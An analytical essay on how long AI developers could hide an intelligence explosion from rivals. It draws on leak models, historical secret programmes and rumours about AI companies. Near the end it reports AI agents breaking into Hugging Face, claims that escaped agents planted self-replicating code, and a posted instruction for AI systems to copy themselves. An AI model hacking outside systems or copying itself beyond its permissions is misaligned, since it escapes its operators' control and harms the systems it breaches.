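The physicist David Robert Grimes built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that conspiracies as large as a faked moon landing would soon have come out. Suppose that *N* people know a secret and that each has a chance *p* per year of giving it away, on purpose or by accident. On average there will be *pN* leaks a year. If leaks happen independently, the chance of at least one within *t* years is

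1 − e^(−pNt)

To estimate *p*, Grimes took three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. The first was PRISM, the NSA programme that Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it. Setting the formula equal to one half gives *p* = ln 2/(30,000 × 6), or 3.9 in a million, though Grimes used a slightly different equation and got 4.09 in a million. The second case, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same figure. The third, a scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI, gave 245 in a million.

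| People who know | Leaks per million people per year | Length of the secret | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 1 year | 0.8% |
| 2,000 | 245 | 4 months | 15% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 4 months | 93% |
| 50 | 4,000 | 4 months | 6% |

Using Grimes's main estimate of *p*, the yearly chance that any one person who knows a secret exposes it, a company could tell 2,000 employees about an intelligence explosion and have less than a 1% chance of exposure in a year. If *p* were a thousand times higher, exposure within four months would be almost certain with 2,000 people but not with 50. A small project staffed mostly by AI systems would therefore be much easier to hide.

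The simple formula is better for these cases than Grimes's own equation. He used the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year, so his leak rate can never exceed one a year. This matters little when leaks are rare, but in the 93% case his equation gives only 28%, the most it can give for a four-month secret, however many people know.

Critics found a different mistake soon after the paper appeared. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) objected that the graphs for groups whose members die off show the total chance of exposure rising and then falling, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. The journal's editor accepted the point but replied that the paper's conclusions rested on groups of constant size, which the mistake doesn't affect. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation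 and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk over time correctly but keeps the old estimate of *p*.

The bigger problem is Grimes's estimate of *p*. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, complained that it comes from only three cases and that the numbers of people involved are guesswork. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 people at the NSA, including janitors, when the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, *p* is a hundred times higher. Grimes used six years for both the PRISM and FBI secrets, so his *p* for the FBI is 60 times higher only because he divided by 500 people instead of 30,000.

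Counting too many people makes *p* too low. Using only exposed secrets probably makes it too high, since the data leave out conspiracies that nobody has discovered. Grimes recognized both problems and thought that his generous headcounts more than made up for the second. He may be right, but this can't be checked because nobody knows how many secrets have been kept.

The model also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006, an AT&T technician named Mark Klein alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Newspapers reported his claim but little changed, whereas Snowden, years later, had documents. The public may likewise ignore a rumour that an AI company has made a breakthrough, but a competitor doesn't need proof before it reacts. OpenAI started its effort on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing only rumours that Anthropic was working on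 it.

For AI companies, *p* is unknown. Nobody outside them knows how many employees share a given secret, and the companies have no reason to publish a list of secrets they have kept. Many employees own shares that a damaging leak could make less valuable, which should lower *p*, while fear of what the company is building should raise it. That fear can also affect many employees at once, so the formula's assumption that leaks are independent may be wrong.

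Mills's report allows a very rough check. It cited more than two dozen sources. If 24 of them were employees, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 10,000 staff, and if this was the only such leak in a year, *p* would be 0.24%, or about 600 times Grimes's figure. Some of the sources may not have been employees, and 10,000 is only an assumption. But the calculation makes a figure a thousand times higher than Grimes's look reasonable for leaks about the existence of strong internal models. It doesn't measure how likely the same people are to hand over training methods. Somebody who talks to a reporter about a danger may be quite unwilling to help a competitor, so each kind of secret needs its own *p*.

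Grimes left out the risk that outsiders discover the secret themselves. If outsiders would uncover a project once a year on average, the exponent becomes −(pN + 1)t, and the chance of exposure in the 50-person case rises from 6% to 33%. A company can reduce pN by telling fewer people, but its data centres and contracts will be just as visible.

### Less publication and tighter security

Developers have been restricting some of the information that the fourth step treats as beyond their control. They publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, and in 2025 some were also slower to publish safety information. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety testing, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks. Transformer noted that Google had promised the White House to publish reports on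 all significant new public models. Even if the delay didn't break that promise, outsiders didn't know for weeks whether Google had tested the model at all.

Security is also tightening. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that it would start sweeping its offices for hidden surveillance devices, and by March 2025 it had built an in-house security team, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Zinner describes a much broader plan in Anthropic's current safety policy, an "eyes on everything" programme under which the company would record critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders.

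A programme like that could make secrets last much longer. If it cut the yearly leak rate from 4,000 per million people to 400, a secret that 2,000 people shared for four months would have a 23% chance of exposure, down from 93%. It might not work so well in practice, because an employee can describe a result over dinner without touching a company computer. It should be better at stopping people from copying weights or large numbers of documents, since those have to leave through a network or on a device.

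Some changes expose more of this work to outsiders. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam McCandlish said in the statement reported by ETV Bharat. This means more people know its secrets, although the company can bind them with contracts. Developers also need customers and investors, which gives them reasons to reveal what their models can do. They have much less reason to reveal methods or weights, which the new security measures protect best.

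### Finding out and catching up

A leak shortens D, the time rivals take to find out about a developer's work. If the leak lets them reproduce the work, it also shortens R, the time they take to respond.

News reports, satellite images, disclosure laws and share-sale documents almost all reveal that a developer has made an advance. In the AI cases from 2026, this usually took between a few days and a few months. Anthropic's competitors learned about its threshold from the filing in November, but they couldn't build anything with that knowledge. Papers, recruits, distillation and theft can help competitors reproduce an advance. Developers have some control over papers and distillation but not over recruitment or theft, although security measures make theft harder.

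So the fourth step is fairly convincing about the existence of a large project and the rough strength of its models, at least if the explosion lasts many months. It is much less convincing about methods and weights. A rival could know for most of an explosion that it was losing without knowing what methods the front-runner was using.

The two kinds of leak aren't completely separate, because knowing that something is possible helps others do it. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It announced that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to think before answering, but it didn't publish the method and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, with its paper, 130 days later. It's unclear how much the announcement helped, since DeepSeek may already have been working along similar lines. But anyone who had doubted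 the approach now knew it worked, and could put people and chips on it with much less risk of wasting them.

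## What earlier secret programmes show

Rivals have had reason to spy on AI companies for only a few years. Historians know much more about how older government programmes kept and lost their secrets, because archives have opened and participants have talked. The American atomic bomb, the Soviet biological weapons programme and a British discovery in cryptography are hard cases for the claim that nobody can keep rivals ignorant for long. They differ in how many people knew the secret, what got out, who learned it and how much time the information saved those who learned it.

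### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can release more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In early 1939 physicists didn't know whether each split released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that it did and that Germany might use the reaction in a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes how Szilard tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results among themselves.

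On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, France's leading nuclear physicist, that a cable about secrecy might follow. None had come by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working at Columbia University, had found the same thing but held back their papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that if the Americans held out, Joliot-Curie would have to join them, because they could read his results but he couldn't read theirs. An AI developer that keeps its results secret while everyone else publishes has the same advantage.

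At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promptly agreed to help. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. He then said that he would publish.

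Smyth's official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the French refusal to one published letter. Weart gives several other reasons. The French believed in open science, feared that somebody else would publish first, and needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power. An American news service had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their discovery. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. Szilard was only a guest at Columbia and, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, was paying for his research with borrowed money. Fermi might have carried more weight, but he wrote to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard did and didn't mention secrecy.

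In April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). This convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist warned his government, and German scientists wrote to two ministries. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. Szilard had wanted to keep the result from Germany, but within weeks it had helped to start a German programme.

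A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the sensitive ones only to a few researchers. The committee had no legal power, but by then German troops were overrunning France, and physicists who had objected to secrecy a few months earlier accepted it.

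Fermi had already agreed, very reluctantly, to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons. A reactor could therefore use ordinary carbon to slow its neutrons down, which helps keep the chain reaction going. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. So a few people at Columbia kept one number from some of the world's best physicists for the rest of the war. This is a clear case of a rival failing to find out in time, though it took luck, since a more careful German experiment would have made the secrecy useless.

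### What the silence gave away

The censorship that hid the carbon result also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, to the possibility of secret bomb research. In 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals for work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that the research had become secret because those countries were trying to build a bomb. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* records that he wrote to several scientists and officials about this, including Stalin.

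The effect of his letters is uncertain. In some accounts Stalin read them and started a bomb programme at once, but the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether he ever saw the one addressed to him. In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume. By then its spies had obtained British documents about a bomb, so it might have given the order without the letters.

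Flyorov inferred from the gap in the journals that a project probably existed, but he couldn't tell from this how far it had got or which methods worked. German physicists could see the same gap but missed the clue. The news of Hiroshima astonished those the Allies had interned in England, and some at first suspected propaganda.

Silence is informative only if it would be surprising without a secret project. Suppose Flyorov had initially put the chance of a secret project at 10%. If journals would go quiet 90% of the time when a project existed and 5% of the time when none did, their silence should have raised his estimate to 67%. Now suppose an AI company that rarely publishes would stay quiet 95% of the time during an intelligence explosion and 90% of the time otherwise. Its silence should raise a 10% suspicion only to 10.5%. The leading developers already publish little, which would hide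 a future secret better than suddenly stopping would. A rival would learn more from changes in what they still do regularly, such as releasing models and selling access to them.

### How much the spies took

About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* gives a total of over 600,000, probably because staff turnover was high. Most of the workers had no idea what the project was for.

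Information often leaked from the Manhattan Project. The project's official history, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), records more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached people who weren't supposed to have it, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

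If those leaks came from 130,000 people over about two years, the rate was roughly six leaks per thousand workers per year, more than a thousand times the main rate in Grimes's model. Yet most of the public learned about the bomb only when the government announced it. A leak did little damage if the people who heard it couldn't tell what it meant.

Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Stalin is said to have known about it long before Harry Truman, who learned of it fully only after he became president. The best-known spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) describes a fourth, the engineer Oscar Seborer, whose role stayed hidden for 70 years. The laboratory's security staff tapped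 telephones and read letters, but Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015) that they didn't catch a single spy there.

One reason the Manhattan Project's security staff missed Soviet spies is that they were mostly focused on keeping the project secret from others. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that they also had to hide it from Germany, Japan, American politicians and the American public, and that they largely succeeded. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that Congress would learn how much it cost and cut off its funding. He also couldn't be very selective about whom he hired, because many of the best scientists sympathized with the Soviet Union.

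Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees spied, but they handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of the spies independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. The second copy was valuable to the leaders of the Soviet project because it suggested that the first was not an American trick, and they had reason to think that Stalin would have them shot if their first test failed.

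The design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore. The Western Allies had bought most of the world's supply. Extracting enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb from poor ore would have been slow and expensive, but poor ore was good enough for making plutonium. By failing to protect the design, the Allies lost much of the benefit of controlling the ore.

### How much time the spies saved

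The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that without espionage it could have built one by 1951 or 1952. By his estimate, espionage saved two to three years, which shortened the Soviet lag behind the United States by about a third or slightly more.

Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the Soviets saved any time, because their scientists checked what they received so carefully, but he accepts that the information greatly reduced their uncertainty. In a comment below his article, Wellerstein also says the time saved is hard to measure, because the scientists redid the work independently and most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* agrees with Holloway, reasonably arguing that checking a design is usually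 easier than inventing one, but describes his figure as apparently a subjective guess.

American forecasts provide a rough check. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate that the Soviet Union would need about five years to build a bomb. The physicist Arthur Compton, who had run one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, was much further off. He thought in 1948 that it would take at least four more years, and said he wouldn't be surprised if there were no Soviet bomb before 1970. The 1946 forecast is close to Holloway's date for a Soviet project without spies. The 1946 forecasters may have judged Soviet science fairly well and been wrong mainly because they didn't know about the theft.

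Two years could matter even in a slow race. In 1948 Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention, but he agreed in 1950. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes this partly to his belief that Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out.

### The official report on the bomb

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published its own history of the project, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalls that both people who wanted to inform the public and people responsible for secrecy supported publication. Those responsible for secrecy reasoned that too many people knew too much for complete silence to last. They thought an official account would set a limit on what could be disclosed, and the government could act against anyone who went beyond it.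 In the foreword, Groves threatened such people with severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, shows how the censors chose what to leave out of the report. They kept basic nuclear physics, because foreign physicists already knew it or could work it out, but removed the engineering of the bomb, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The plutonium works at Hanford had used a fifth of the project's resources but got two paragraphs. Groves and his advisers also wanted the report to name more people, because Groves feared that scientists who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit in public.

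In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, the physicist Frank von Hippel rejects a recent description of the Smyth Report as a misinformation coup. Still, the report's omissions could reveal information. Soviet translators noticed that the second edition had dropped a sentence about a "poisoning" effect in plutonium production, which alerted them to the problem. Gordin thinks the report helped the Soviet project considerably, as a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new engineers. He agrees with critics who told Groves that even the general outline of the American programme would save a rival time.

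Smyth thought that his report and the spies had mattered little compared with knowledge of the basic principles and the certainty that a bomb would work. The bombing of Hiroshima had given everybody that certainty. He had an interest in this conclusion because he wrote the report, but his comparison with the hydrogen bomb is a good one. The United States released no official information on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union tested a true two-stage design in 1955, three years after the United States did. It is unclear whether spies helped with the Soviet design.

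### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for much longer before its main rivals understood it. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. Under this cover, tens of thousands of people worked on weapons based on plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases.

Western governments had suspicions. Satellites photographed some of the buildings, but a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory from above. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Independent researchers confirmed the airborne release only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

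Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a network far larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of this account. By then the British and American governments had confronted Soviet leaders in private, so most of the public didn't learn about the programme until the 1990s.

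If 30,000 people kept the secret for 15 years, there was one decisive leak in 450,000 person-years, a lower rate than Grimes's main estimate. Biopreparat had advantages in keeping secrets that no AI company has. Its employees couldn't travel freely or talk to a free press, and many knew only their own part of the work. Still, its record is strong evidence that a secret shared by thousands of people need not come out quickly.

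Biopreparat provides much less evidence about copying. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969 and didn't restart it after the defections, so Pasechnik's information didn't save any rival development time. It allowed governments to put pressure on the Soviet Union, but about 15 years later than they might have.

### Public-key cryptography

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, lost the secret of public-key cryptography without a leak. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. With public-key cryptography, the recipient instead publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second, private key that decodes it.

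Around 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. His solution works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a related way for two people to agree on a secret key in public.

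GCHQ shared the work with its American counterpart, the NSA, but told almost nobody else. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found essentially what Cocks had found about three and a half years earlier. As far as anyone knows, none of the five had any hint of the British work. GCHQ didn't acknowledge it until 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

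The agency therefore kept its discovery secret for 24 years, but it had the method to itself for less than four. Tight security can't prevent outsiders from having the same idea. Faster computers were making secure communication a more common problem, so more people were looking for a solution. The method also takes only a few lines to write down and needs no special materials. A new AI training technique could be similar, at least if rivals have enough computing power to test it.

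### How well the comparison fits AI

Counting only matching as a response, D and R differed greatly among the three programmes.

| Secret | Time to find out (D) | Further time to match it (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb design | Almost none | About 4 years |
| Scale of the Soviet biological programme | About 15 years | Nobody tried |
| Practical public-key encryption | 24 years | None, since others had matched it after about 3.5 years |

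Fuchs had passed on a description of the plutonium bomb by June 1945, a month before the Americans first tested one. The Soviet Union still needed four years because it had to find ore, build reactors and produce plutonium. In the cryptography case, outsiders matched GCHQ's work long before they learned of it. Adding D to R can therefore overestimate how long a lead will last, because a rival doesn't always have to find out about the work before matching it.

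AI work is much easier to copy than a bomb. One spy gave the Soviet Union 162 micrograms of uranium-235, but a uranium bomb needs kilograms of it. A thief could send the complete weights of Kimi K3 over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in three and a half hours. R might fall from years to hours for a rival with enough chips.

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium ore, and a rival without them would be in a position like the Soviet Union's in 1945. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controls on information and controls on materials may strengthen each other. It also predicts that spying will matter less if progress comes mainly from making models bigger, because spies can't steal a data centre. They could still pass on many engineering details, such as how to prepare data or assemble the computing power.

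Skill and judgement are harder to steal than documents, because experienced researchers can often tell which ideas are worth trying without being able to explain why. The Soviet Union couldn't hire Fermi, and it didn't fully trust the spies who later fled there. An AI company can recruit from its competitors and pay to use their models, whereas the Soviet Union couldn't buy access to American bombs. Spies may also be easier to recruit in AI companies, since private companies carry out fewer background checks than governments and the penalties for stealing from them are lower.

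The governments behind the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat could also censor newspapers, restrict travel and imprison people who talked. A company can't do this, so it probably couldn't hide a large project for as long as they did. The two programmes would be a better guide to AI secrecy if a government took over AI development. A small project staffed mostly by AI systems would have more in common with GCHQ, where few people knew the secret and the main danger was that someone else would rediscover it.

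All three secrets date from before today's internet. Flyorov had to search journals by hand while serving in a war, but a modern analyst could have software monitor thousands of researchers' publications, job changes and public posts. The internet would have made the Manhattan Project's 1,500 leaks much easier to piece together. It would have done less to expose the carbon measurement, because the few people who knew the number had decided not to write it anywhere a rival could look.

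Wellerstein points out that the scientists and generals who argued about atomic secrecy in the late 1940s had different aims. Many scientists dismissed secrecy because it couldn't preserve an American monopoly for ever. Generals such as Groves wanted it to delay other countries and make a bomb more expensive for them. By the generals' standard, a secret can be worth keeping even if it eventually gets out.

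A delay matters more when the technology is improving quickly. GCHQ's head start of three and a half years made little difference, partly because computers were too slow for the agency to make much use of its method. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but the Soviet Union still built its own. AI may be different, because Mozilla estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a four-year delay would produce a lead of about 400-fold under the copying-lag formula.

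## Does misinformation keep rivals ignorant?

The internet helps rivals piece together scattered leaks, but it also spreads many false ones. The fourth step of the argument assumes that rivals have whatever information they could find. But if they can't tell which reports to believe, they might stay ignorant for some time after a developer's secrets get out.

### Available but not known

People can be ignorant of something even if it isn't well hidden. They may believe a false report, miss a true one among thousands of others, or read the true one and not believe it.

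False reports can come from deliberate deception, hype or honest mistakes. A government that flies the same bombers past foreign observers several times to make its fleet look larger is deceiving them. A chief executive who calls a good product superintelligent may be hyping it, half believing the claim and not caring much whether it is accurate. An analyst who misreads a photograph has made an honest mistake. The difference matters to rivals because a deceiver adapts. If rivals start to rely on satellite pictures, the deceiver will build dummy sites, whereas better pictures will usually correct an honest mistake. Rivals can learn to discount hype, but then they may also discount the same person's accurate claims.

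### How much a leak should change minds

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a given company has begun an intelligence explosion and that, if it has, there is an 80% chance of a leak claiming so. Among 1,000 such companies, 20 would have begun one, and 16 of those would have a leak. If 20% of the other 980 companies also had a leak, 196 leaks would be false, and only 16 of the 212 leaks, or 7.5%, would be true. If just 1% of the 980 had one, about ten leaks would be false, and 62% of all the leaks would be true.

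A leak multiplies a reader's odds that a claim is true by the rate of such leaks when the claim is true divided by the rate when it is false. Readers who start with different suspicions will therefore draw different conclusions from the same leak.

| Probability before the leak | After it, if false leaks appear in 20% of cases | In 1% | In 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 29% | 80% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 62% | 94% |
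| 20% | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |

An insider who wants to warn the public can't do much about the number of false leaks, but can offer evidence that false leakers rarely have. Logs of a model doing months of research, or a large set of internal messages about it, are much harder to invent than a post announcing that the explosion has started. If leaks with such records appeared in 40% of cases where an explosion had started and 0.1% of cases where it hadn't, seeing one would raise the probability of an explosion from 2% to 89%.

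Several insiders could also come forward separately. With the noisier leaks, which appear in 20% of false cases, two independent leaks raise the probability to 25%, three to 57% and four to 84%. But ten accounts repeating one anonymous post count as a single leak.

A company that wanted to hide an explosion could gain from false alarms about itself. If they raised the false-leak rate from 1% to 20%, a genuine leak would leave the public 7.5% sure of an explosion instead of 62%. The company could plant false leaks, though strangers may spread enough of them on their own. False leaks work less well on rivals. A competitor whose own research is speeding up might already put the chance at 20%. Even with the higher false-leak rate, a leak would raise that to 50%, which may well be enough for the competitor to act.

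### Rumours about AI companies

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported, based on two anonymous sources, that several researchers had written to the board beforehand about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) described the discovery as coming from a secret project named Q\*, which could solve simple mathematical problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery* reported that Reuters had not seen the letter and that a source told The Verge the board never received it.

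Wilder stories soon followed. Cointelegraph's *Outrage that ChatGPT won't say slurs* described a letter on the anonymous forum 4chan in which a supposed insider claimed that Q\* could break AES-192 and AES-256, two standard forms of encryption.

Part of the original rumour was true. In July 2024 a Reuters story carried by TechCentral reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and that two people had watched what staff told them were demonstrations of Q\*. *OpenAI launches new series of AI models with 'reasoning' abilities* (Sriram, Paul and Tong, 2024) reported its release that September. The project turned out to be important, but the letter to the board remains in dispute and nothing OpenAI released supported the claim about encryption. Anyone who dismissed the whole rumour in 2023 because of the 4chan letter would have missed almost ten months' notice of OpenAI's first reasoning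 model.

A rumour from 2026 is closer to the numerical example, because it was about self-improvement. Focus' *Штучний інтелект Google міг створити розумнішу версію самого себе* reports that a well-known leaker called lyra posted "huge congRatulationS Indeed" on X and tagged Google DeepMind. Many readers took the capital letters to stand for recursive self-improvement, though Google had announced no such thing. lyra then complained that Google had cancelled lyra's access to internal test models because of the leaks. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google DeepMind, replied that he had no idea which access keys lyra meant.

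A post of three capital letters takes almost no effort to write and contains nothing anyone can check. Kilpatrick's reply didn't address the main claim, and even a direct denial would have been weak evidence, because a company with something to hide would probably deny it too.

The rebuttal of a doubtful claim can also mislead. In September 2026, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang told CNBC that the head of an AI laboratory, whom he didn't name, believed escaped AI agents had planted self-replicating code all over the internet. Viewers had no good reason to believe this second-hand story, but some of the arguments against it were weak. Townhall's *Andrew Yang Says AI Has ‘Polluted’ the Internet With Self-Replicating Code* (2026) called it "wildly untrue", partly on the grounds that models lack the access they would need to run themselves on outside systems. But OpenAI's agents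 had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. The article also noted that nothing happened after an X user posted an instruction for AI systems to copy themselves, which is weak evidence against Yang's claim.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in had itself met with disbelief. On 27 July Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, wrote that holes were beginning to form in the company's account. METR investigated, and in August it found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Some suspicion was reasonable, since a story about surprisingly powerful AI can help the company that sells it. Also on 27 July, ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) that Altman had said the world had entered the singularity. OpenAI's alarming report about the break-in was true, but readers got it in the same week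 as this claim from its chief executive.

Elon Musk went further on 22 November, two days after the announcement that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. Both men knew about the proof and disagreed mainly about what to call it. Talk like Musk's may not give anybody a false belief about what a model can do, but it leaves an insider without distinctive words for a real warning.

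### Doubt as a political tool

Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was more worried about misinformation in the other direction. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), he argued that companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the harm from smoking. He thought most of the scepticism at the time was honest, but that uncertainty about the subject would make such a campaign effective.

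His second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), was about remedies. Baum's summary in *October Newsletter* was that psychologists have found misinformation hard to correct once people have absorbed it, so he put more weight on preventing its spread.

Baum was writing about public debate and policy. A campaign of doubt would work differently from a flood of false leaks, by lowering the suspicion people start with, and a company could do both at once. If the campaign lowered that suspicion from 2% to 0.5%, even the better kind of leak, which appears in only 1% of cases where the suspicion is false, would leave the public 29% sure instead of 62%.

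In 2026 the heads of AI companies were more likely to exaggerate their progress than to deny that superintelligence was possible, so Baum's forecast looks wrong so far about the main direction of misinformation. It may still apply to how companies deal with regulators. Competitors should be much harder to mislead this way, because they see what similar methods do in their own laboratories.

### The missile gap

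American intelligence overestimated Soviet missile strength in the late 1950s, which shows that professionals can misjudge a rival for years and may think it stronger than it is. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile. Within weeks it launched the first artificial satellite, and many Americans came to believe that it was building a large and dangerous lead in missiles.

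Some of this was deliberate deception. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had organized mass production of these missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, records that the agency's analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados adds that the Soviet Union had recruited an American colonel with access to the national intelligence estimates. Khrushchev could therefore find out what the Americans believed about him.

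The American side hyped the missile gap. The Air Force leaked its own high estimates, and Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the gap to attack President Eisenhower. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that high numbers helped both the Air Force and the Democrats, and that the public often mistook estimates of what the Soviet Union *could* build for forecasts of what it would build. According to the National Park Service, Eisenhower had evidence from spy planes, but his administration couldn't cite it without revealing how it spied.

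American analysts also made honest mistakes. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their first long-range missile, which was cumbersome, while they developed a better one. But Soviet engineers kept testing it, so American analysts assumed that the army would deploy it widely. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, made more accurate estimates of the long-range programme. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told WGBH that even the Air Force had misread the data without meaning to mislead anyone.

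True reports got lost or failed to convince. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It listed Plesetsk, a real site, as one of four "possible" sites, and it couldn't confirm any outside the test range. A year later Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said the missile gap was a hoax. Parkinson and Potter write that his word alone was not enough to settle the matter.

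Satellite photographs settled whether the Soviet Union had a large force of long-range missiles. The United States recovered its first usable satellite film of the country in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 the pictures were good enough to identify launch complexes. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a national intelligence estimate, put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. An estimate from early 1960 had forecast 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The true number at that time was four. Forecasts for mid-1963 also fell.

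| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 |

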